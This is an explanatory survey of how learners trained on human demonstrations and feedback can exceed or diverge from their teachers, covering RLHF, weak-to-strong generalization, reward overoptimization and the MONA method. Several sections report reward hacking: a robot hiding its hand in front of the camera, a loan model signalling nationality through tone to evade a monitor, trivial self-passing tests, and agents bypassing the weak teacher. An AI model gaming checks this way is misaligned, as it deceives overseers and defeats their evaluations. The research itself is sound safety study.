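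A program summarised each person's choices as a short list of rules. Four rules predicted 87% of the experienced researcher's choices. The learner followed the rules with a probability that shrank over time, and otherwise used or explored its own policy, which it improved with the game's reward. Suay also handicapped the second teacher by running the game at about five times normal speed in one test and forbidding the longer pass in another.

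| Teacher | Teacher's average (seconds) | Learner's final average (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced researcher | 10.4 | 15.2 |
| Practised 100 games | 10.5 | 15.7 |
| Practised 10 games | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| Practised 100 games, fast simulation | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| Practised 100 games, no long pass | 5.2 | 16.0 |
| None | – | 14.3 |

All the learners did much better than their teachers, and the worst demonstrations led to final results as good as the rest. But the learner without a teacher also kept the ball for longer than any of the people, so the game's reward was enough to exceed human performance, and the demonstrations mainly made learning faster. With the experienced researcher's rules, the learner kept the ball for an average of 14 seconds after 7.9 hours of simulated play instead of 13.5 hours. The rules did poorly when the program followed them without further learning.

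Suay's other approach turned demonstrations into extra reward. An inverse reinforcement learning program assigned each state a value Φ(s), and the learner received a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. With γ = 1, the bonuses along a run add up to the value of its last state minus that of its first, so the learner earns no net bonus by returning to the same state. Bonuses of this form guide the learner without changing which policy is best, so even poor demonstrations can't mislead it permanently. In a maze and a version of the video game Super Mario, these learners also ended up outperforming the demonstrator.

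Even training on the true score doesn't guarantee that a learner will outdo its demonstrator. Brown and colleagues report that DQfD, an algorithm that combines demonstrations with training on the game's own score, beat its best demonstration in only 14 of 41 Atari games. The approach needs a score that captures what the trainer wants and enough practice to find something better.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

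A learner may already know more about a task than its teacher does, and need the teacher only to show which task to do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this with language models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. This is imitation of a teacher that is often wrong. They measured the result as the *performance gap recovered*:

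PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (Burns et al., 2023) tests whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform that weaker teacher. It measures how much the student closes the gap between the teacher's performance and that of the same strong model trained on correct labels. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of this gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest teachers, but more than 40% in some pairs closer in strength. When the student was a reward model for a chatbot, it usually recovered only about 10%.

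The students did better than their teachers partly because they imitated them imperfectly. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained to fit the teacher's labels should reproduce the teacher's errors too. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned those errors, even within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that the student's performance depends on how good the weak teacher is and on not training the student too much.

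Burns and colleagues reduced this copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The method helped less, or lowered performance, when the two models were close in ability.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a much larger improvement. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods for a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23 on predicting which chat answers people prefer. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. Their best method also scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code.

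*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes several of the methods. One estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example and uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's answer with the student's own prediction. Suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 0.8, while the teacher chooses B and is right 60% of the time on similar examples. The weights are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for A and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for B, so A's probability becomes 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73. The student then trains on this corrected label instead of the teacher's.

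That method had a PGR of 0.78 in the small models. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by only half a point, which was within the noise. They think they failed to draw out the larger model's opinions well enough for the correction to work.

The score of 0.97 also relied on help that a weak teacher couldn't give. The Claude agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that knew the correct answers, and use the scores to choose what to try next. Some of them bypassed the teacher. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and told the strong model to pick it. The researchers disqualified such entries.

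Experiments like these are meant to simulate people teaching a model more capable than themselves, but Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the real case may be harder. First, the training data for their strong models already included a great deal of human-level work, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. The training data for a model more capable than people would include few examples of work at its own level. Second, such a model would probably be very good at predicting what people would say, which would make its teachers' mistakes easier to copy.

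## Whether a rewarded learner outdoes its trainer or departs from the trainer's aim

A learner trained on human reward can outperform its trainer because it chooses its own actions and the trainer only judges them, whereas an imitator that copies perfectly can only match its demonstrator. How the reward-trained learner behaves depends largely on the discount factor γ, which sets how much later reward counts. A learner that gives later reward more weight may find a route its trainer doesn't know, but it may also find ways to collect reward that the trainer never meant to give.

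### Directions or a destination

Suppose the trainer in the maze knows a 21-move route to the water but not the 19-move one. A learner with γ = 0 compares moves only by their immediate reward, so the trainer has to mark the right move in every cell. If the trainer praises the moves along the route they know, the robot will take 21 moves.

Suppose the trainer gives a single +1 when the robot arrives and nothing before. This reward is useless with γ = 0, because every move except the last earns 0. With γ = 0.99, the reward for arriving on the 19th move is worth 0.99¹⁸ at the start, or about 0.835, and the reward for arriving on the 21st is worth about 0.818. The learner therefore prefers the shorter route, which its trainer has never thought of.

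Knox and Stone describe this as a tradeoff between work for the trainer and work for the algorithm. Setting γ = 0 makes the algorithm's task much easier, but the trainer has to micromanage the robot. When γ is near 1, the trainer can use reward to specify the goal, the route or a mixture of the two, and the learner has to work out the rest.

They also noticed that nearly all earlier researchers had chosen short-sighted learners, apparently without discussing it. Programmers who write their own reward rarely set γ below 0.9, while researchers using human reward had chosen values such as 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9, and TAMER uses 0. One group had used 0.99, but its learner took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its value.

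### A learner that can look ahead

To find out what γ does, Knox and Stone needed a learner that could pursue any of these objectives well. Otherwise a failure at γ = 0.99 might only mean that the planning was poor. Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, runs two processes side by side. TAMER fits its usual prediction of the trainer's reward, Ĥ(s, a). Meanwhile a standard planning method, *value iteration*, works out how much predicted reward the robot can collect from each cell:

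V(s) ← maxₐ [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the cell that the move leads to. Each update passes information back by one cell, so a high reward at the water gradually raises the value of more distant cells. The program repeated the update for all 30 cells about 40 times during each 0.8-second step. When a trainer pressed a key, the robot's plan adjusted within a few moves.

This kind of planning is possible because the designers gave the program a map of where each move leads. Such a map is easy to provide for a 30-cell maze but hard to provide for a robot in a kitchen.

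### Approval without end

People give more praise than criticism, and a far-sighted learner can exploit the difference. Suppose a trainer presses "good" for each step towards the water and stays silent when the robot steps back. A robot that steps forward and back for ever collects an average of 0.5 per move. With γ = 0.99, that is worth about

0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.99² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

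Knox and Stone call such a loop a *positive circuit*. Reaching the water ends the episode, so the robot can earn no more reward after that. The last move is therefore worth making only if it earns more than about 50 points. Each key press gives 1 point, and nobody can press a key 50 times in under a second. The same presses would be enough to train a myopic robot. The last move would need about 5 points with γ = 0.9 and fewer than 2 with γ = 0.7, but with γ = 1 no finite reward is enough.

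The researchers first looked for this problem in old data. They took the reward models fitted to 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car, and had a reinforcement learning program maximize the reward from each one at 15 values of γ. At γ = 1, all 19 resulting agents got the worst possible score, never getting the car up the hill within the 400-step limit. At γ = 0.99, 18 did. As γ rose, the agents drove worse but the predicted approval per episode went up. The five agents that the researchers watched at γ = 1 all went round in circuits.

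Those trainers had taught myopic agents, though, and might have given different feedback if they had seen a car circling. So the researchers ran the maze experiment with live trainers, each teaching a robot with one of five values of γ. After they excluded incomplete and careless sessions, 42 trainers remained, seven to ten for each value. Training stopped once the robot had reached the water five times, or after 300 steps.

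Robots did worse as γ rose. Significantly fewer reached the water all five times at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was also significant (p = 0.0006). Within each group, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than the ones that did. Some trainers seem to have noticed this. All the trainers with myopic robots gave more reward than punishment, while most with γ of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One trainer at γ = 0.9 wrote that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

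Punishing more often didn't reliably remove the loops. Knox and Stone checked the reward model from each of the 42 sessions and found at least one positive circuit in 35 of them, or 83.3%. (The preview of results in their paper gives 86.6%, which doesn't match the count.) About half of the trainers who mostly punished still created a positive circuit.

A designer could prevent positive circuits by making every reward negative, so that the robot always learns to end the episode as soon as it can. Knox and Stone reject this because it assumes that every ending is a good one. A robot that learns only to stop losing points will fall down a hole if the hole is closer than the water, and the trainer has no way to discourage this.

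### Back to the start

Their alternative was a *continuing* version of the maze, in which a robot that reaches the water returns to the start and goes on collecting reward. With the trainer described above, who praises every step forward, repeated trips to the water now earn 1 point per move, for a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99. Stepping forward and back is still worth 50, so the robot goes to the water.

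This works because the trainer's generosity no longer affects how the policies rank. Suppose the trainer adds 0.5 to the reward for every move. In the continuing maze, every policy's return rises by 50, so the ranking stays the same. In the episodic maze, the return of an endless loop also rises by 50, but the return of a 19-move trip rises by only 8.7.

Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with the continuing maze and 107 usable sessions. The relationship between γ and failure disappeared. Robots with γ = 0.99 succeeded fully most often, with 19 of 23 reaching the water five times, although the values below 1 didn't differ significantly. Robots with γ = 1 did worst, with 12 of 23, which is unsurprising because without discounting any endless stream of positive reward adds up to infinity. For γ of 0.9 or less, the more successful robots had now received proportionally more praise, as one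 would expect.

The researchers describe this as the first consistently successful training of a far-sighted learner by live human reward. But a myopic robot had learned the route about as well, so it was not yet clear that the extra foresight helped.

### Off the route and round the obstacle

They tested this on the robots that had reached the water five times. First they started each robot from the ten cells off the best route, where it might never have been during training, and allowed it 100 moves. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 robots reached the water from all ten cells. Success was less common at lower values of γ. Part of the difference could come from experience, because robots with different values of γ may have visited these cells more or less often during training.

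In the second, harder test, the researchers put an obstacle two cells short of the water, which blocked the best route but left a longer one open. They set the predicted reward for moving into the obstacle to 0, since the trainer had never had a chance to judge that move. Nine of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 found the longer route, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1, and none with γ below 0.9.

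A robot that has learned only which moves earned praise has no basis for taking the detour, so the nine that took it must have learned something about where the water was. The ten that failed had the same γ and the same planner. Presumably their trainers had mostly rewarded moves along the route, and looking ahead can't recover a goal that the rewards don't contain. Trainers could choose how to give rewards, and praising each correct move is an obvious choice.

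Neither test shows a robot outdoing its trainer. Every participant had steered the robot to the water three times before teaching, and the quickest route was not hard to see. The evidence supports little more than what Knox and Stone call a "tantalizing prospect", that a learner might end up with a far better policy than its trainer had in mind. But the robots could act sensibly where nobody had taught them.

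### Where the remedy stopped working

Updating every cell 40 times per move is impossible in a task with billions of states, so practical algorithms do most of their computation on states near the learner's current one. Knox and Stone therefore built a version of their algorithm that planned only along paths of up to 40 moves from the robot's current cell, and compared it with the original in the continuing maze at γ = 0.99.

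The median robot in the new version took 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 in the original. The researchers again attribute this to praise. Every cell starts with a value of 0 and most rewards are positive, so the cells the program has updated soon look better than the rest. The robot therefore stays near home, and the program keeps updating the same cells. Until the robot gets near the water, the trainer can't correct this by rewarding moves there.

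Starting all the values high would make unknown cells attractive, but the robot would then ignore its trainer for a long time while it visited everything, which Knox and Stone expected people to find frustrating. With the weaker planner, making the maze task continuing gave no clear improvement over the episodic version. In Mountain Car the same change helped by as much as 153 steps per episode at γ = 0.99, but the car still drove best at γ = 0.7 and got steadily worse above that.

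The last experiment added a black pit closer to the start than the water. The combination of the original planner and a continuing maze again did best. In the episodic maze, however, significantly more robots reached the water ten times with the weaker planner than with the stronger one. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was too poor to find the positive circuits.

They concluded that designers should use myopic learning for current applications and leave far-sighted learning to research. This advice concerned small tasks and key presses, but the odd result with the pit applies more widely. If the objective is wrong, a learner that is worse at pursuing it may do more of what its trainer wants.

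### What comparisons change

Preference comparisons avoid only part of this problem, because they leave the zero point of the reward open and the designer has to decide whether rewards are mostly positive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) shifted the predicted rewards to average zero. They also removed endings that depended on the agent's behaviour, so a simulated robot that fell over no longer ended its episode, and an Atari game became one continuous run as far as the agent could tell. They removed these endings because an ending gives away information about the task. Knox and Stone's reason is different, but the result is close to what they recommend.

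Learners trained on human feedback came close to, and occasionally beat, learners trained on the task's real score. On a set of simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons to train agents that nearly matched those trained on the real reward. In the driving game Enduro, agents score by passing other cars, which they rarely manage by random exploration. People tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on 5,500 of their comparisons outperformed one trained on the game's score with the same kind of algorithm. Chance may have played a part, since there was only one run with human feedback, but it is reasonable to think that the agent did better because people rewarded progress before it had passed a car.

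They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand and got a less elegant backflip. This is a fairly clear case of a learner doing what its trainers couldn't easily have demonstrated.

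The same post describes a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects, with people judging its attempts from video. It instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping, and the evaluators approved. OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge.

The robot didn't need a concept of deception to fool people, because a reward model fitted to approval of videos rewards whatever looks good on video. Language models fooled their evaluators in much the same way when they became more convincing without becoming more accurate. The white lines worked because somebody noticed the problem and knew what information the evaluators lacked.

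Another failure resembled a positive circuit. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The early clips had covered only part of what made play good. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this, because people then saw how the agent acted on the reward they had taught it.

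### Too much of a good score

The pit experiment suggests that one could measure how hard a learner should pursue an imperfect reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A model that writes one answer and receives one score has no later rewards to discount, so γ matters little here. The designer can instead vary how far training moves the model from its starting point.

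Human judgements would have been too expensive for this, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large *gold* reward model. It compared pairs of answers, and the researchers fitted smaller *proxy* reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to its choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model, so they could see both the score that training maximises and the score it is supposed to improve.

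They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far the result had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, between the new distribution of answers and the original one. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 10 answers gives 1.4 and choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

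best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of 10 answers raises the true score by 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000, while the proxy score keeps rising.

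Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed that it held for 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after the fact. The second formula can't be right near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely did better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but didn't exploit the proxy any more than smaller ones. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model worked no better than stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

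Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise that happened to raise it, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. A decline means that the two must diverge more systematically at high scores, as they do when a hand is in front of a camera.

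The problem persists in some newer methods that have no separate reward model and instead adjust the language model directly to fit people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with another language model's preferences used in place of the gold score.

### How much pressure the data can bear

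Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, answers have independent true scores with a standard deviation of σ, people make M comparisons, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. If the policy may move a divergence of at most K from its starting point, its expected improvement can't exceed

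σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the divergence and the logarithm of the amount of data limits how much the learner can gain. If p is 1%, the ceiling with 600 comparisons is about 2.3 standard deviations, and a divergence above 2.6 can't raise it. With 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, the ceiling is about 4.2, which is less than double, and a divergence above about 8.7 can't raise it.

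Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, varying the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew in line with √(log M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. The law also held roughly when about a third of the labels were wrong. But the judge was again a model, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a new policy by reinforcement learning.

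The rise and fall isn't inevitable either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy can be wrong without doing any harm. If it adds the same constant to every answer's true score, it still ranks the answers correctly, and choosing the best of n can only help. Errors do harm when they favour the behaviour that optimisation selects, which depends on the setting. In the maze, an added constant does harm because the robot collects it on every move, so the longest episodes earn the most.

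Designers can also refit the reward model as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated refitting with new human judgements slows overoptimisation, but that each round helps less than the last. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compares the problem to regulating a company, and calls the part of the proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't support "rent". It concludes from controlled experiments that frequent audits keep rent down. Refitting and auditing both need a judge who can tell that something has gone wrong.

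### Deliberate short-sightedness

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, consider what to do when the judge can't detect reward hacking, which they divide into two kinds. In single-step hacking, one bad action gets a high reward. In multi-step hacking, several actions together earn a reward that none would have earned alone, as when a learner disables a check and then breaks the rule it enforced. Multi-step hacking is harder to spot because the early steps can look harmless and damage the evaluation of the later ones.

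Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, sets γ to 0. In each state the learner chooses the action with the highest

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the ordinary reward for that step and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer is whoever gives the reward, whether a person or a program. This is close to TAMER, in which the trainer also looks ahead on the learner's behalf, and Farquhar and colleagues cite Knox and Stone's work as a precedent. Knox and Stone put up with short sight because far-sighted learning went wrong. In MONA it is a safety measure. A learner that gains nothing from later rewards has no incentive to prepare a trick now that will pay off later.

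They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, giving both methods the same rewards.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the first model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of proper tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward and wrote better code.

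In the second task, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then approved or refused the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it made better decisions than the finances alone allow, because it had learned to signal nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote approvingly of a low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little to spare. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as the finances allow.

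The third task was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the episode when a box went in. An agent that planned far enough ahead pushed one box in front of the camera and then collected the reward for both boxes. A MONA agent pushed one box into the hole, which ended the episode.

As the agent in this grid planned over more steps, it went from failing the task, to doing it properly, to blocking the camera. With accurate approval from the overseer, planning a single step ahead was enough. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but over a range of horizons it still did the task without cheating.

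### What the overseer can foresee

MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on the outcome. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried rating each rewritten application by passing it to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and scoring the resulting decision. Although γ was still 0, the model soon learned to convey nationality to that copy through its tone, because using the outcome had brought the hidden information back into the reward. Consulting better-informed judges carries a similar risk. If the overseer set up a market in predictions about each loan, traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on a good result without mentioning that anything was wrong.

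So the overseer has to judge plans in advance, and the learner is confined to plans that look good to the overseer. The learner can still outperform the overseer. Suppose approval measures how well things would go if the overseer took over after the next action. The learner then picks the best next action in every state, and by a standard theorem its policy collects at least as much reward as the overseer's own. In the maze, a trainer might habitually turn left at a junction and need 12 moves to finish from there, yet be able to see that they would need only 9 more after stepping right. The learner would step right, whereas an imitator, even with unlimited data, would copy the left turn.

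But a learner trained with MONA won't find plans that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's surprising move of 2016 would be difficult if not impossible to learn this way. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules decide who has won. Where the reward is only an estimate of what people want, a high-scoring plan that nobody understands could be brilliant or could be a trick like the hand in front of the camera, and a person can't tell which from the score.

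MONA also does nothing about single-step hacking, such as code that stores the expected answers or a reply that flatters the user. It removes an incentive for long-range tricks but doesn't guarantee that they won't occur, since a myopic agent can still carry out the first half of one by chance. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of that time, because they thought better monitoring was enough for those. They intended it for later systems whose hacks people can't reliably detect, and for special cases in which even rare disguised failures are unacceptable.

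It is still unclear whether a realistic overseer could give good enough approval. In the grid with the camera, the approval came from an exact calculation of how a well-behaved agent would do, which nobody has for a real task. In the released data from that experiment, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task properly in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task properly in 99.9%. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact calculation with approval that a program had learned from examples. With the best learned approval, the agent didn't cheat either, but it did the task properly in only 11.9% of episodes.

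Lack of practice may explain most of what looks like a large sacrifice of performance for safety, because Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps and the original experiment used about a million. The absence of cheating is weak evidence too, since an agent that can barely do the task has had little chance to discover the cheat.

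## Demonstrations followed by feedback in language models and robots

Feedback is nearly useless while a learner can't do anything. Two clips of a robot twitching on the floor look equally bad, so a trainer's choice between them carries almost no information. Copying demonstrations quickly produces reasonable behaviour, but the learner tends to stall near the demonstrator's level. Most systems therefore learn from demonstrations first and from feedback afterwards.

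### Games that feedback alone couldn't teach

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this combination on nine Atari games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their program first trained a policy to imitate human play. A judge then compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. The program fitted a reward model to the judge's choices and used it to improve the policy by reinforcement learning. Each update also used the demonstrations, penalising the policy when it did not rate the expert's recorded actions above the alternatives.

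The learner had no access to the game's score. In most runs, the judge was a program that chose the clip with the higher score, in up to 6,800 comparisons.

Without demonstrations, the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration. In Hero, extra comparisons did not help agents without demonstrations. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outplayed agents with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. In these games even a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, helped a lot. Ibarz and colleagues say that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

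They give two reasons. An agent that explores at random visits few interesting situations, so the judge has little to compare. Comparisons also convey only a few hundred bits per hour.

Adding feedback to the demonstrations beat pure imitation in eight games, all but Private Eye, although the paper's abstract counts seven. In two games the agents also surpassed the human demonstrator. In Private Eye, the comparisons used as feedback badly hurt performance unless the program added its own, which always ranked a clip from a demonstration above a clip of the agent's early play. In Enduro, the expert played badly, and agents did better without starting from the demonstrations.

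### Summaries, instructions and chat

Three projects set the pattern for language models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method to many kinds of instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Meta trained a chatbot on far more comparisons (*Llama 2*, 2023).

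| Project | Demonstrations | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | About 117,000 summaries | 64,832 comparisons |
| InstructGPT | Answers to about 13,000 prompts | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers to each of about 33,000 prompts |
| *Llama 2* | 27,540 answers | 1,418,091 comparisons |

The demonstrations in the summarisation project were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned a model on them and then applied RLHF, using reinforcement learning to maximise

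R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

Here x is the post, y the summary, r the reward model's score, π the model in training and π_SFT the supervised model it started from. The last term penalizes the model for moving away from π_SFT. If training makes a summary ten times as likely as it was under π_SFT, the penalty for that summary is about 2.3β. The penalty keeps the model's summaries close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and makes the model less likely to produce only one style of answer. The demonstrations therefore continue to influence the model while it learns from feedback.

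People preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times as large only 43% of the time. The models generated their summaries at a temperature of 0, so the supervised models already had whatever benefit comes from averaging out individual mistakes.

Length accounts for some of the improvement, because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. After an adjustment for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model to those of the Reddit users about 65% of the time. Judges gave the model's summaries the top mark for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the users.

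This is a measured case of a learner surpassing its demonstrators, but they were easy to surpass because they were people adding a summary line to a forum post. The judges were paid workers with detailed instructions about what makes a good summary. In one example, a user wanted tips for a first date at the beach. The supervised model's summary mentioned the date and the beach. The feedback-trained model's summary also said that the pair would cycle there and that the user was nervous and excited, details a careful human writer could easily have included.

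For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the models' answers. Ranking is efficient because putting four answers in order gives six pairwise comparisons, and putting nine in order gives 36. The 33,000 prompts therefore produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Most of the ranked answers came from models that had already learned from demonstrations.

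Ouyang and colleagues also used the demonstrations to set the zero point of the reward model's scores, which comparisons don't determine. They shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. A positive score then means the model predicts that people will like an answer better than a typical demonstration.

In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model (175 billion parameters):

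- 85% of the time to GPT-3, the model it started from;
- 71% of the time to GPT-3 with a prompt containing well-chosen examples;
- 73% of the time to the same model after training on demonstrations alone.

The model trained on demonstrations did better than the prompted one when each was compared with the same baseline, although the last two figures, which are within each other's margin of error, might suggest that the demonstrations did no more than a good prompt. The kind of demonstration also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues trained two other versions of GPT-3 on about a million examples each from public collections of language tasks, and people preferred the model trained on the contractors' answers to either one.

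To check whether the contractors had taught the model only their own tastes, the researchers hired judges who had contributed no training data. These judges preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors did. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on a few individuals, although the new judges were hired through the same companies.

### Writing and comparing at Meta

Meta's team first preferred demonstrations, which carry more information per example. They then checked 180 handwritten answers against answers from a model trained on such answers, and found that the model's were often as good. So they moved most of their effort to collecting comparisons, and ended up with about 51 for every demonstration.

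*Llama 2* justifies adding feedback after demonstrations by what annotators do well. Even skilled people write answers of very uneven quality, and a model that imitates them learns the bad answers along with the good ones. People are "arguably" more consistent when they compare answers, and they can recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. This is an interpretation by Meta's researchers, who didn't measure the same annotators at both tasks. They also say that a supervised model can't write better than the best annotators, which is a little too strong, since an imitator can sometimes average out its teachers' mistakes.

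Comparisons also had limits when the two answers were similar in quality. When annotators had called one answer "significantly better", Meta's reward model for helpfulness scored that answer higher 80.7% of the time. When they had called the difference negligible or were unsure, it scored their preferred answer higher only 54.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. People also agreed with each other less on such pairs. These pairs presumably become more common as the language model improves and gives fewer bad answers.

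The team collected comparisons in weekly batches, because a reward model quickly becomes inaccurate when the language model starts writing differently. To train the first four of five successive versions, the team had the language model generate several answers to each prompt, then fine-tuned it to reproduce the answer that the reward model scored highest. They used no conventional reinforcement learning for these four versions. One version got worse at writing rhyming poems because it was trained only on answers from the version just before it. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions solved the problem.

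None of these projects held the amount of human work constant. InstructGPT was trained on the same data as the supervised model it was compared with, plus tens of thousands of rankings. The results show that feedback improves a model that has already learned from demonstrations, but not that spending the same hours on more demonstrations would have achieved less. Meta's check of 180 answers is, however, a reason to doubt that more demonstrations would have helped much.

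### The puzzle of the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues suggest that supervised training falls short because the log-loss treats an invented fact much like a harmless choice between synonyms, rewards a model for reproducing poor demonstrations, and leaves it prone to the compounding errors of behavioural cloning.

These are reasons to use comparisons, but they don't explain why a reward model should be fitted to them first. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, skips that step and adjusts the language model directly to fit people's choices. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model fitted to a set of comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. Answers that the language model generates later don't add any either, because no person judges them. Yet the two-stage method usually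 performs better than DPO.

In an idealised setting, Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same result. Suppose training maximises the expected reward plus a bonus for variety. The best policy then gives each answer y a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), so

log π(y₁) − log π(y₂) = r(y₁) − r(y₂)

If people prefer one answer to another 88% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model puts the answers' scores 2 points apart, and a policy trained on those scores makes the preferred answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. A direct method fits the difference in the policy's log-probabilities to the same 88% and also gives 2. The two methods agree in general only if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences and both methods find the exact optimum.

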